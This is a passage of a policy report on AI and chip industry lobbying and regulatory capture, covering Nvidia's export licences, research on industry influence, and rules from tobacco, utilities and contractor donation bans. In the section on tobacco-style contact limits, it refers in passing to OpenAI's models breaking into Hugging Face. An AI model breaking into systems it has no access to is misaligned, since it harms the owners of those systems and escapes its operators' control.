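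All three measures were already in the Senate's version of the defence bill when the scandal over Huang broke, and the House committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2. In late October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. China denies that she is a spy, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Huang admitted an affair with her but says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied on his behalf.

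The scandal probably helped the measures, since their sponsors cited it when they called for a vote. Democrats had also just won Congress, and the White House had changed its approach. It opposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 but contributed provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act in 2026, without endorsing the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Nvidia successfully lobbied against chip limits in 2025 with the White House's help. In 2026 it had less help and was losing, which suggests that the administration's position matters more than the company's spending.

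On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the measures needed, agreed to include them in the defense policy bill. Neither chamber had voted on the final bill by 4 December. The most recent floor votes recorded in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* were in July, when the House passed its own version by 219 to 206 and a Senate motion to begin debate failed by getting 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed.

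### The December hearings

In June 2026 Huang declined to testify publicly to the Senate Banking Committee and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. On 1 December he answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed House session. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) relies on lawmakers' accounts of the session. According to Gregory Meeks, the House committee's senior Democrat, Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied.

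Huang also said he had regularly deleted messages, including those with Trump, and promised to keep them in future. The White House had given him guidance on his testimony. Mast said Huang was asked about a reported $25 million donation from Nvidia towards Trump's White House ballroom, and replied that the White House had solicited it and he considered it an "honor" to contribute. None of this proves that Nvidia bought a decision. But the donation was not a campaign contribution, so a limit on election spending would not have stopped it.

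At a public Senate hearing two days later, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. When Banks asked about the lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, Huang said he did not know the details of the bill. AP reports that Senator Warren concluded that Huang couldn't be trusted to police himself and that Congress had to pass laws. Trump wrote that if Congress found nothing, it should end its inquiry.

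### Limits on access to the executive branch

A tax on lobbying or a ban on election spending would barely affect a chief executive who can message the president. Requiring officials to record every conversation with a licence applicant would address this kind of access more directly, and could have let Congress learn about Teter's call and the Chinese companies' edits months earlier. No lawmaker or campaign group appears to have proposed a public log for export licensing.

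The nearest thing to a limit on lobbying over chip exports is an internal Commerce Department policy. In 2025 Kessler reportedly told staff to limit their contact with companies and enter all meetings in a central spreadsheet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. At the time, the department had what officials called its worst licensing backlog in 30 years. Staff cuts and vacancies also contributed, so the backlog doesn't show that the policy failed, but it does show a risk in applying the contact limits that governments use for tobacco companies to chip licensing. Logging meetings without limiting them would slow officials down much less. The log could be published after a delay to protect customers' names, though it would miss Huang's messages to Trump unless it also covered the White House.

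Federal law requires officials to recuse themselves from decisions in which they, a spouse or a minor child have a financial interest, but it doesn't cover adult children's holdings or apply to the president. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but they haven't shown any such influence. Congress could extend the recusal rule to adult relatives, or ban officials who work on chip licences from owning chip stocks. Nobody seems to have proposed either change specifically for export licensing. Both would restrict officials rather than companies, so Nvidia would remain free to speak and petition.

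Representatives Jefferson Shreve, a Republican, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, introduced the BIS STRENGTH Act, which would let the Commerce Department appoint 25 technical experts at competitive pay, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). These experts could check applicants' claims. The Congressional Research Service also raises the option of barring the government from taking a share of chip sales. A government that gets 25 percent of each H200 sale has a reason to approve it even if Nvidia doesn't lobby for it.

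Congress can also use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets committee leaders demand licensing information. Meeks and Warren did so in December 2025, two weeks after Trump's H200 announcement (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). Mast used the same law to publish the records eleven months later, after the bureau had approved nearly 880,000 chips. A statute could make that release automatic, for example by requiring the department to publish approved quantities and buyers every three months.

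## What researchers have found about industry influence and rules to curb it

The disputes over SB 53 and Nvidia's licences may not be typical. Researchers have looked beyond them by interviewing people who work on AI policy, counting what appears in public documents, and analysing data on lobbyists and elections. Only some of the statistical studies test rules that limit influence, and none of those is about AI.

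### What AI policy experts say

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, staff at American think tanks and advocacy groups, and a few Europeans. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

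Under one definition, regulatory capture occurs only when industry influence causes a policy that harms the public. A company that lobbies for a good rule therefore hasn't captured the regulator, and neither has a company that benefits from a bad rule it had nothing to do with.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
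| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and access | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
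| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the bodies that write standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more material than they can check | 1 |

As examples of agenda-setting, the experts said companies tell officials that regulation would lose the United States a race with China, and offer their own voluntary safety policies as the model for any law. The former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, and compared debating them on those details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

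Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. They also worried that rules would favour some goals over others and that agencies wouldn't enforce them. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. This supports Ball's view that technology companies rarely lobby for rules that shut out rivals.

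Most of the experts interviewed did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. They would have had trouble agreeing on a test for capture, because they named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the experts at random and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Many of the experts worked at universities or think tanks, where people see industry research money more often than private meetings in Congress. The ranking is also out of date on donations, because the AI super PACs started more than a year after the interviews.

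### Safety work as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety work can itself set the policy agenda. In their view, open-source releases, tests of models' abilities, and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) can steer governments towards voluntary standards. Their argument is conceptual and uses examples, and they did not study a sample.

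Their best example is testing. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to rely on in voluntary commitments, under which a company adds protections if a test finds a dangerous ability. But they also say the science of testing is too new to write into law. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023, and in his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei gave the same reason for not legislating "too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, which makes the voluntary commitments look more credible.

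The two claims are compatible, because a test can be good enough for a company to act on as a precaution but too unreliable to justify a fine. But if the science is the obstacle, the objection should weaken as the science improves, so a legislator could ask a company what evidence would be enough for a binding rule. SB 53 takes a middle course by letting each developer set its own thresholds and fining those that break their own plans.

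Yew and Judge's open-source example is weaker evidence of influence. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts many open-source systems, but others wanted the exemption too. Their third example is that using AI systems to supervise other AI systems makes it harder to say which person is responsible for a failure.

Yew and Judge say that these techniques may well protect people and that their argument is about the techniques' other effects. The argument is hard to turn into a limit on lobbying because officials need the test results.

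### What companies put in writing

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying large amounts of complicated technical material. They collected 13,698 public comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. After removing very short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and supplementary documents, they had 2,664.

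The researchers used an AI model to find the sources that each comment cited and sorted these into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared how often different types of commenter cited each kind of source, adjusting for comment length. In the table, a value of 1 is the rate at which businesses cite that kind of source.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
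|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | No clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any group except individuals, and they mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited far more legal sources, which suggests that businesses leave the legal arguments to the associations.

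Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters made 55 percent of all the self-citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of those citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. This finding is tentative because businesses made only 117 such citations.

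These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with studies, at least in public comments. But citations are a poor measure of the information that only companies have. A developer can describe its unpublished test results without citing anything, and an official might learn more from that than from ten references to published papers. The researchers also left out documents attached to comments, including any studies by the companies themselves.

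Tran and colleagues call businesses "issue advocates", who narrow officials' choices, and civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen them. Their data don't really support these labels, because they didn't record what each comment asked for. For example, a campaign group can cite 50 varied sources that all support the same demand. The researchers also couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule.

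Companies have advantages in news coverage, lobbying and testimony to Congress as well as in comments. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways that companies and governments can bring about regulatory capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. They found 249 instances. The most common justification for resisting rules was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles.

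The list of 27 is broad enough to include "playing victim", or complaining publicly about unfair rules, so a company with a justified complaint would count as taking part in capture. The coding was also difficult. Two people labeled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same labels for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own discussion group but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, so the results depend heavily on which articles they read. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

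The interviews, Yew and Judge's examples and the news articles all suggest that companies gain a lot of influence by shaping how officials think about a problem. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers draw on much of the same earlier literature and some of the same public statements. The interviews and the comment study are more independent of each other, and both suggest that overloading officials with information is not a major tactic. If so, a rule limiting the length or number of companies' written submissions would achieve little.

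### Public expertise, independent funding and fair procedures

Wei and colleagues mainly recommend strengthening government and outside groups rather than restricting companies. They want government to have more in-house technical expertise, and they suggest fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops measurements and standards. A government engineer can repeat a company's test, notice what the company left out, and tell a lawmaker which questions to ask.

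The government wouldn't need to check every claim to deter misleading ones. Suppose a misleading claim gains a company $1 million if nobody notices and costs it $10 million in penalties and lost trust if somebody does. If officials reliably check more than about one claim in ten, the company should expect to lose money by lying. Public expertise therefore makes information from lobbyists more useful, because officials who can check claims give companies a reason to be accurate.

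Technical experts in government can be biased too. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical staff sometimes make Congress less likely to pass the most extreme regulations. This could mean that the staff catch bad ideas or that they share the industry's outlook. Companies also help fund some technical posts in government, and an official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to avoid upsetting one. Hiring more engineers helps most when taxpayers pay their salaries and the salaries are high enough to keep them in government.

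Expertise inside government doesn't automatically inform the public. According to Yew and Judge, the UK's AI Security Institute often doesn't publish its test results or say whether companies acted on them, for security and intellectual property reasons. Legislators without access to these findings may have to rely on the company's account.

The second recommendation is independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors. Academics who study large models often need computing power that only companies can provide, so they may choose questions that suit those companies even if nobody asks them to. When a researcher at an AI ethics conference asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, a large share had. Public grants and public computing would give researchers another option.

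Auditors have a more direct conflict of interest, because an auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. A government could fix this by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditors itself, so that developers couldn't shop around for an easy audit. This would strengthen an audit requirement more than limiting what companies say about it while legislators are debating it.

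The third recommendation is procedural safeguards, such as watchdogs, independent reviews of rules, appointed public advocates and public comment periods. These make officials hear from people who wouldn't otherwise get a meeting. One European expert said the earliest stage matters most because the first draft sets how everyone thinks about a law, so comment periods that open after that draft may come too late.

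Safeguards of this kind can slow policymaking, and officials can hear people's views without acting on them. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text. The agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. A comment period therefore doesn't guarantee success for either industry or the public.

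Most of the experts doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence. OpenAI's staff could object to Brockman's donations because each was a single, simple fact, but a year of dinners and briefings would be much harder to object to. Wei and colleagues describe all their recommendations as preliminary and tested none of them.

### Former officials and cooling-off periods

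Companies can also gain access by hiring former government employees. The experts Wei and colleagues consulted disagreed about how much this mattered in AI, though several expected it to increase once agencies had rules to enforce. One mentioned that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

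The best evidence on what such connections are worth comes from Congress. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist lost a connection but no knowledge of policy. The lobbyist's revenue fell immediately, by 24 percent on average, and stayed lower. In a 2010 column, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at about $177,000 a year, based on an estimate of 20 percent.

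A senator might leave because of a political change that would hurt the lobbyist's business anyway, such as the party losing its majority. To address this, the researchers looked separately at a small number of unexpected departures. An early version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), reports a sharp fall after those departures too.

This shows that clients pay for access, but not that access changes laws. Clients may overestimate what a connection can do. The lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so clients valued other things, such as expertise and connections to other people. These findings can fit Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mainly help lawmakers, since senators may be more willing to accept a draft amendment from someone who used to work for them.

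Cooling-off periods are meant to reduce the value of these connections by making former officials wait before they lobby. Former US senators can't lobby Congress for two years after they leave, and former House members can't for one year. Senior staff face a one-year limit, which for House staff mainly covers their former office or committee. The federal rules mainly restrict contact with former colleagues, so a former senator can join a lobbying firm straight away and tell its other lobbyists whom to call and what to say.

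The length of a cooling-off period matters less if the connection lasts a long time. If a staffer's old boss stays in the Senate for ten more years, a one-year wait removes only a tenth of the time the connection is useful. But knowledge of an agency's plans goes out of date much faster. An official who leaves the Commerce Department knowing what the next chip rule will say could help a chip company a great deal that month and hardly at all two years later. So a cooling-off period for officials who write AI rules might do more good than one for congressional staff, especially if it also covered behind-the-scenes advice.

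Cooling-off periods may also affect who takes government jobs. In *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011), the economists Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that in states with such laws, the commissioners who regulate electricity and other utilities had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to work in the private sector afterwards. The laws might have caused these differences by deterring people with industry skills, although states that adopt them may also differ in other ways.

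Cooling-off rules could deter experts from government work, which would be a serious problem in AI, where few people understand the most advanced models and most of them work for companies. An engineer may turn down a short government job if it means giving up two years of industry work afterward. A narrower rule could let former officials return to research but bar them from contacting their old agency or advising on its pending rules. The government could also pay them during the wait. Courts haven't upheld every cooling-off law, so a narrow rule may be legally safer too.

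### Would null results on spending bans carry over to AI?

Before the *Citizens United* decision in 2010, many states banned corporations from spending their own money to support or oppose candidates. In 2014 the political scientists Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner compared elections with and without such bans, using data on 49 states from 1968 to 2009. They found that the bans had little effect on which party won or on how well incumbents did.

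The economists Cailin Slattery, Alisa Tazhitdinova and Sarah Robinson looked at tax policy instead. *Citizens United* overrode the bans in 23 states at once, so they could compare how taxes changed there and elsewhere. They could not detect any significant effect on state tax rates, tax breaks for companies or tax revenue ten years after the ruling.

These large studies give reason to doubt that banning corporate election spending would transform politics. Companies in states with bans could already influence politics in other ways, such as lobbying and employee-funded political committees, and they may have made little use of their new freedom to spend on elections. If so, a new ban would remove only a small part of their influence, on AI policy as on other issues.

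But the null results are less informative about the AI industry than about the companies in these studies, because La Raja and Schaffner measured which party won, and the AI networks spend on both parties. If Leading the Future replaced every Democratic critic of the industry with a friendly Democrat, and did the same on the Republican side, the balance between the parties wouldn't change. The Bores primary was a contest between Democrats, so its result wouldn't affect a measure of party success either.

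Taxes are also a poor comparison for AI safety rules. Nearly every company pays taxes, so each has a reason to let others pay for lobbying to lower them. By Olson's logic, a few AI developers facing a single audit requirement have a much stronger reason to spend money on lobbying. Their lobbying could also be more effective, because voters are likely to notice a tax change sooner than an amendment to an AI bill.

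Averages can hide this kind of effect. Suppose corporate spending had cut a tax rate by one percentage point in two of the 23 states and had no effect in the other 21. The average cut would be less than a tenth of a point, which ordinary changes in state budgets could easily obscure. A study of taxes across many states can rule out a large general effect much more easily than a large effect on a single bill that one industry favours.

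The null results are therefore strong evidence about party control, moderate evidence about broad economic policy, and weak evidence about narrow rules for one industry. A better test for AI would compare individual legislators' votes on AI amendments before and after the networks spent money in their states. It would also need to include legislators the networks never targeted, since some may have changed their votes after seeing what happened to Bores.

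## Limits applied to tobacco, utilities, contractors and Huawei

Governments have already restricted the political activity of several other industries. Those rules provide better evidence than theory does of how a limit on AI companies would work, who would enforce it and how companies would get around it.

### Tobacco companies and contact limits

The strictest rules on contact between officials and an industry apply to tobacco. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". That wording is too general to guide officials' contact with the industry, so the treaty's members adopted detailed guidelines in November 2008 (WHO, *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*).

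Under the WHO guidelines, officials should deal with tobacco companies only when "strictly necessary" to regulate them, and in public whenever possible. Governments should refuse draft laws that the industry wrote and voluntary codes that it offers in place of binding ones. They should also keep its employees off advisory bodies, penalise it for providing false information, and either ban its political contributions or require full disclosure of them. The guidelines rest on the principle that the industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict".

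The guidelines encourage governments to act as far as their own laws allow, and no international body can fine a government for ignoring them, so each country writes its own rules. The Philippine Department of Health ordered its staff to meet the tobacco industry only when strictly necessary, with public notice beforehand and published records afterwards. Ireland relies partly on its general lobbying law of 2015, according to Global Tobacco Index's *WHO FCTC Implementation of Article 5.3*.

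Global Tobacco Index's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025) scores 100 countries on how well they resist the tobacco industry. Civil society groups answered 20 questions about each country, on matters such as unnecessary meetings with the industry, its part in drafting policy and officials' conflicts of interest. A lower score means less interference.

| Country | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
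| Brunei | 14 | 1 |
| Finland and the Netherlands | 34 | 4 (tied) |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 17 (tied) |
| New Zealand | 61 | 53 |
| Philippines | 70 | 68 (tied) |
| United States | 94 | 98 |
| Dominican Republic | 98 | 100 |

The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so Article 5.3 doesn't bind it. Countries that have accepted the rule often do badly too. Despite the health department's order, the Philippine score worsened from 58 in 2021 to 70 in 2025, according to SunStar's *Health Justice says tobacco industry interference worsening* (2025). That order could bind only the department's own staff, but legislators and other ministries also make decisions about tobacco. Of the 90 countries that the groups had also scored in 2023, 46 got worse and 34 improved, according to Expose Tobacco's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate*.

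The index can't show whether limiting contact leads to better policy. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd in two years, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) gives the repeal of its "smokefree generation" laws as a main reason. So the index counts a weaker tobacco policy as a sign of interference, even though a government might repeal a law because voters wanted it to. The groups that score countries also campaign for stricter tobacco rules.

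### Would the tobacco rules suit AI?

Critics often compare technology companies to tobacco companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, argued that large technology firms fund academic research for some of the same reasons that tobacco firms did. Its remedies, such as making researchers publish their funding sources, concern universities. Climate campaigners have asked for something closer to Article 5.3. The Fossil Free Politics coalition wants EU institutions to keep oil and gas lobbyists out of policymaking and cites the tobacco rules as a precedent.

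The tobacco rules work, to the extent they do, because officials don't need the industry's help. Independent researchers established decades ago that smoking kills, and a health ministry can raise a tax without help from cigarette companies. An AI regulator depends much more on information from companies, and government testers can examine a new model before release only if the developer gives them access.

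AI companies' conflict of interest with the public is also less complete than that of tobacco companies. A cigarette company can't make its main product safe, while an AI company can make a model safer and may gain customers by doing so. AI companies still have a conflict with the public over particular duties, such as paying for an audit that could delay a release. But Anthropic's support for SB 53 would be hard to explain if the whole industry opposed regulation as the guidelines assume tobacco companies do.

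The guidelines would have very different effects on AI policy depending on which parts a government copied.

| Tobacco guideline | Likely effect on AI policy |
|---|---|
| Meet companies only when strictly necessary | Ends informal pressure, but also informal warnings about new models |
| Hold meetings in public or publish records | Puts calls like Nvidia's about the H200 licence terms on the record |
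| Refuse voluntary agreements | Rules out the White House accord, but also agreements that let governments test models before release |
| Refuse laws that the industry helped to draft | Excludes requests like Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 |
| Penalise false information | Makes companies' technical claims more reliable |
| Keep company employees off advisory bodies | Removes conflicted advisers, who are also some of the best informed |

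The rules on records and false information would work well for AI companies. They would burden honest companies little, and officials would learn at least as much as before. The "strictly necessary" test would be a poor fit. It would allow a call about an emergency like OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, but a cautious official would probably refuse a conversation about a problem nobody had thought to ask about, which is often where officials learn most. Jeffrey Kessler's limits on contact with chip exporters carried a similar risk.

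A better version for AI would sort contacts by purpose. Companies could send test results and incident reports freely, but officials would keep a public log of conversations about pending rules, like the one that would suit export licensing. A company could still propose an amendment, but the legislature would publish it with the company's name. In the United States, officials could adopt most of these rules for themselves, since the Supreme Court held in *Knight* (1984) that they have no constitutional duty to listen.

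The tobacco guidelines extend to anyone who works to further the industry's interests. An AI rule with the same scope could also cover universities and nonprofits that take money from AI companies, including safety groups such as Public First Action.

### Utilities and the 1935 holding company law

American utilities once faced much stricter political rules than AI companies do now. By the early 1930s a few holding companies controlled much of the country's electricity supply. When Congress set out to break them up in 1935, they organised a mass telegram campaign in protest. A Senate investigation led by Hugo Black found that many telegrams were signed with the names of people who hadn't sent them. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act despite the campaign.

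One clause banned registered holding companies and their subsidiaries from contributing to candidates or parties in state or federal elections. Another covered anyone such a company employed or hired to argue about its affairs before Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Federal Power Commission. That person had to file a statement with the SEC giving the subject and their pay, and then report their expenses every month.

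Executives could go to prison for breaking the ban on contributions. In 1943 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Louis Egan, former president of Union Electric in Missouri, over a scheme to make illegal political payments.

The 1935 clause applied regardless of how much of their working time people spent lobbying, so it would cover people whom the Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't. If a similar clause had applied to chip companies in December 2025, Jensen Huang would have had to file a statement about his meeting with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, but not about his meeting with Trump the same day, because the 1935 clause didn't cover the president.

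Congress repealed the Act, including its political clauses, in 2005. Supporters of repeal mainly argued that its ownership restrictions kept investment out of the industry. The replacement law gave regulators access to holding companies' books but didn't restrict their political giving.

FirstEnergy, an Ohio holding company, later paid about $60 million to a nonprofit that the politician Larry Householder secretly controlled. Householder became speaker of the Ohio House and pushed through a law that subsidised two nuclear plants. FirstEnergy agreed in 2021 to pay a $230 million penalty. Bribery was a crime with or without the 1935 Act, but to convict someone of it prosecutors have to prove that the money was part of a deal, whereas under a flat ban on contributions they only have to prove the payment.

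### Charging customers for lobbying

Several states have adopted a milder rule that lets utilities lobby but bars them from charging customers for it. Colorado, Connecticut and Maine passed such laws in 2023. State commissions enforce them when setting electricity and gas prices by excluding lobbying and some trade association dues from the costs that customers must cover, so shareholders have to pay instead.

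This rule may change little about how much a utility lobbies. WKAR's *Ballot proposals advance, aiming to get ‘dark money’ out of politics* (2025) reports that Consumers Energy, one of Michigan's two largest utilities, says its political money comes from shareholders and an employee committee, not customers. A ban on charging customers wouldn't affect that money, although the shareholders' profits come from customers' bills.

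The justification for the rule also doesn't apply to AI. A household usually can't choose another electricity company, so the state protects it from paying for political views it may oppose. Someone who dislikes how OpenAI lobbies can cancel a subscription and use a rival's model, and no commission sets chatbot prices. Taxpayers whose money goes to AI companies through government contracts are the closest equivalent to captive utility customers.

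### Michigan's Proposal 2

In November 2026, Michigan voters approved a stronger limit that covers both utilities and contractors. Proposal 2 passed with 81 percent of the vote, according to Apel's *Michigan voters approve ‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot initiative; lawsuit filed*. It bans regulated electric and gas utilities, and companies with more than $250,000 a year in government contracts, from making political contributions to people who run for or hold offices that affect them. The ban also covers people and organisations with "substantial connections" to those companies, according to the ballot wording in CBS News' *Michiganders to vote on limiting political donations by utility companies, government contractors* (2026).

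The ban could cover more than 900 companies and extends to immediate family members, according to The Arab American News' *Two statewide proposals head to Michigan’s November ballot* (2026). Enforcement should be fairly simple for direct gifts, because officials can compare a list of covered companies with the campaign finance reports candidates already file. The restrictions start 18 months after the measure takes effect, according to WXYZ's *Proposal 2 approved by Michigan voters. Here’s what happens next*, so they will probably begin in mid-2028.

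These limits may never take effect. Consumers Energy and DTE Energy, the other large utility, sued in federal court two days after the vote, according to Samilton's *Consumers and DTE sue to block "Money out of Politics" proposal*. They argue that the campaign offered slogans about corruption but no evidence that anyone had traded contributions for favours. Consumers Energy also objects that its employees and their relatives would lose their rights while out-of-state billionaires could keep spending. The Mackinac Center, a libertarian think tank, filed a separate suit over parts of the measure.

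Michigan's measure could cover AI companies directly. An AI company charging $25 a month per user would cross the threshold with 834 state employees as users. It would then be unable to contribute to candidates for governor, and the governor would decide whether to sign an AI safety bill. The objection about billionaires also applies strongly to AI, because an investor without a Michigan contract or a substantial connection to a contractor could spend freely against the same bill.

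### The contractor contribution ban

The federal contractor contribution ban is older and narrower than Michigan's. It forbids contractors to give to federal candidates, parties and super PACs or to pay for their own independent expenditures, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024). The ban starts when the government asks for proposals or when negotiations begin, whichever comes first, and lasts until the contract or the negotiations end. It is meant to stop companies from buying contracts with donations, and a federal appeals court upheld it for that reason in *Wagner v. FEC* in 2015.

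A contractor's executives may still give their own money, because the company holds the contract. OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, but its president, Greg Brockman, could still help fund Leading the Future. Elon Musk's SpaceX is one of the government's largest contractors, and Musk was one of the biggest spenders on the 2026 elections. These gifts are legal as long as the company doesn't reimburse them. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026) warns that even "modest coordination" or the use of company resources can put the company in breach.

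The ban does cover the personal money of people who hold contracts in their own names, so a self-employed consultant with a small federal contract can't give $50 to a candidate for Congress, while Musk can give millions.

An executive often has the same interest as the company. If a safety rule would cut $10 billion from a company's value, an executive who owns 1 percent of it would lose $100 million, which is reason enough to spend personal money where the company may not spend its own. Contractors can also run a political action committee that employees fund voluntarily, and they may pay its running costs.

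Anthropic received a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, so it couldn't give to a super PAC. The ban may therefore restrict the side that wants more AI regulation at least as much as the other side. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* describes how a contractor could give to a nonprofit such as Public First, which could then give to super PACs. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen says there that this would be illegal if the contractor earmarked the money for a super PAC. The law also forbids contractors from giving to anyone "for any political purpose", which may explain why Anthropic barred Public First Action from using Anthropic's first gift, of $20 million, for politics.

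A company can also hold its contracts in one division and make contributions from another. The FEC accepted in 2014 that Chevron hadn't broken the ban by doing this, according to Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025). An AI company could do the same by selling to the government through a subsidiary. The article also lists Google among the contractors that may have given illegally in 2025, directly or through a corporate arm. The chipmaker AMD gave $1 million to Trump's main super PAC before it announced a $1 billion partnership with the Energy Department. The gift may have been illegal if the two sides were already negotiating a contract when AMD gave, but the public doesn't know when the talks began.

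The ban doesn't apply to state elections. Many of the AI requirements now in force are state laws, so a contractor that wants to weaken them can legally spend on the campaigns of the legislators who write them, unless the state has its own rule, as Michigan does.

### Small fines and an FEC without a quorum

Companies that break the contractor ban usually pay penalties far smaller than their contributions. The cases in the table come from the Washington Examiner and Campaign Legal Center, which filed several of the complaints.

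| Contractor | Gift to a super PAC | Fine | Fine as a share of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton Company | $300,000 | $56,000 | 19% |
| Suffolk Construction | $200,000 | $34,000 | 17% |
| Alpha Marine Services | $100,000 | $17,000 | 17% |

Alpha Marine paid its fine even though the super PAC had returned the money. Federal law allows a civil penalty as large as the gift, or twice as large if the violation was deliberate, so the FEC could have asked for much more. At 17 percent, the fine on a $20 million gift would be $3.4 million. The lowest rate of Senator Warren's proposed lobbying tax is 35 percent, so a company could pay less for breaking this law than for heavy but legal lobbying under her plan.

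Even these fines have stopped. The FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or approve a penalty, and it hasn't been able to do either since May 2025. Over the previous year the commission had resolved 180 cases, with penalties totalling roughly $1 million, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). The backlog has doubled in a year to 307 cases.

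On 2 December 2026 the FEC still had only two commissioners, both Democrats. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that a Senate committee had just advanced two Republican nominees and that the full Senate seemed likely to confirm them. Confirming them would restore a quorum, but an enforcement action needs four votes, so any one of the four commissioners could block it. Nearly a third of the pending cases were also close to the five-year limit for bringing them.

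A stronger contractor ban would need larger fines and a regulator that can impose them. Congress could set a minimum penalty equal to the gift, treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one contractor, and publish the dates when contract talks began. None of these changes would stop Musk or Brockman from donating. To do that, Congress would have to extend the ban to executives and large shareholders, as Michigan may have done, which would restrict the rights of individuals as well as companies.

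### Lobbying with federal money

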